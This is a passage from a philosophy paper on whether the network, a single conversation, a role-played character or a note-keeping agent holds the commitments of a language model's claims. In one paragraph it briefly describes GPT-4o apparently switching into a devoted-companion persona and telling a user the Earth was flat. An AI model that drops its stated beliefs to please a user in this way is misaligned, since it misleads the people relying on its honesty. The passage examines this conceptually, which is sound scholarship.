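The network is the natural choice as the holder of stored beliefs, which Chalmers locates in the weights. Experiments with implanted facts also treat the network as the believer, since they train it once and then question it in many new conversations. But it is hard to hold a network to its claims, because it can take part in a huge number of conversations at once and normally none of them has access to the others. If a user objects to something the model told someone else, the user is asking it to defend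 a remark it normally cannot look up.

Muhammad and Sokol et al. both test commitment within a single conversation, where earlier claims stay in the text that the model processes. A user can therefore quote those claims back, and a withdrawal can affect later answers. Muhammad's point about continuity is also less persuasive here, because the model's earlier answers influence what it writes next, regardless of any continuity that readers add.

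Treating conversations as speakers has odd results, though. In the guessing game, 57 and 83 come from two copies that share a past, and neither copy contradicts itself. The only objection to their answers is that both copies inherit the claim to have chosen one number, and the two answers cannot both be right. Developers can also insert claims that the model never made. Lampinen and colleagues did this by replaying scripted conversations, and found that representations of truth changed along with the conversations. A person is not committed to words forged in their name, but a model may be unable to tell which words are forged.

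When a model is obviously playing a part, the character is the best candidate for holding the commitments. GPT-4o may have switched from playing an assistant to playing a devoted companion. If so, the companion said that the Earth was flat, and the assistant never withdrew its claim that it was round. But the same defence could be made for any contradiction. An actor who denies on stage that the Earth is round can be asked about it after the show and held to that answer. To test a character's commitments, a researcher would have to decide before the conversation which character was speaking and what would count as leaving the role.

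Agents that keep notes between tasks can carry commitments from one conversation to another. Suppose an agent tells a client that it has fixed a bug, and records this in a file. In a new conversation a week later, the client reports that the program still crashes. If the agent reads the note, accepts that its claim was wrong and corrects the other entries that relied on it, it has done what Ben wanted from Ann, although the claim and its withdrawal are in different conversations.
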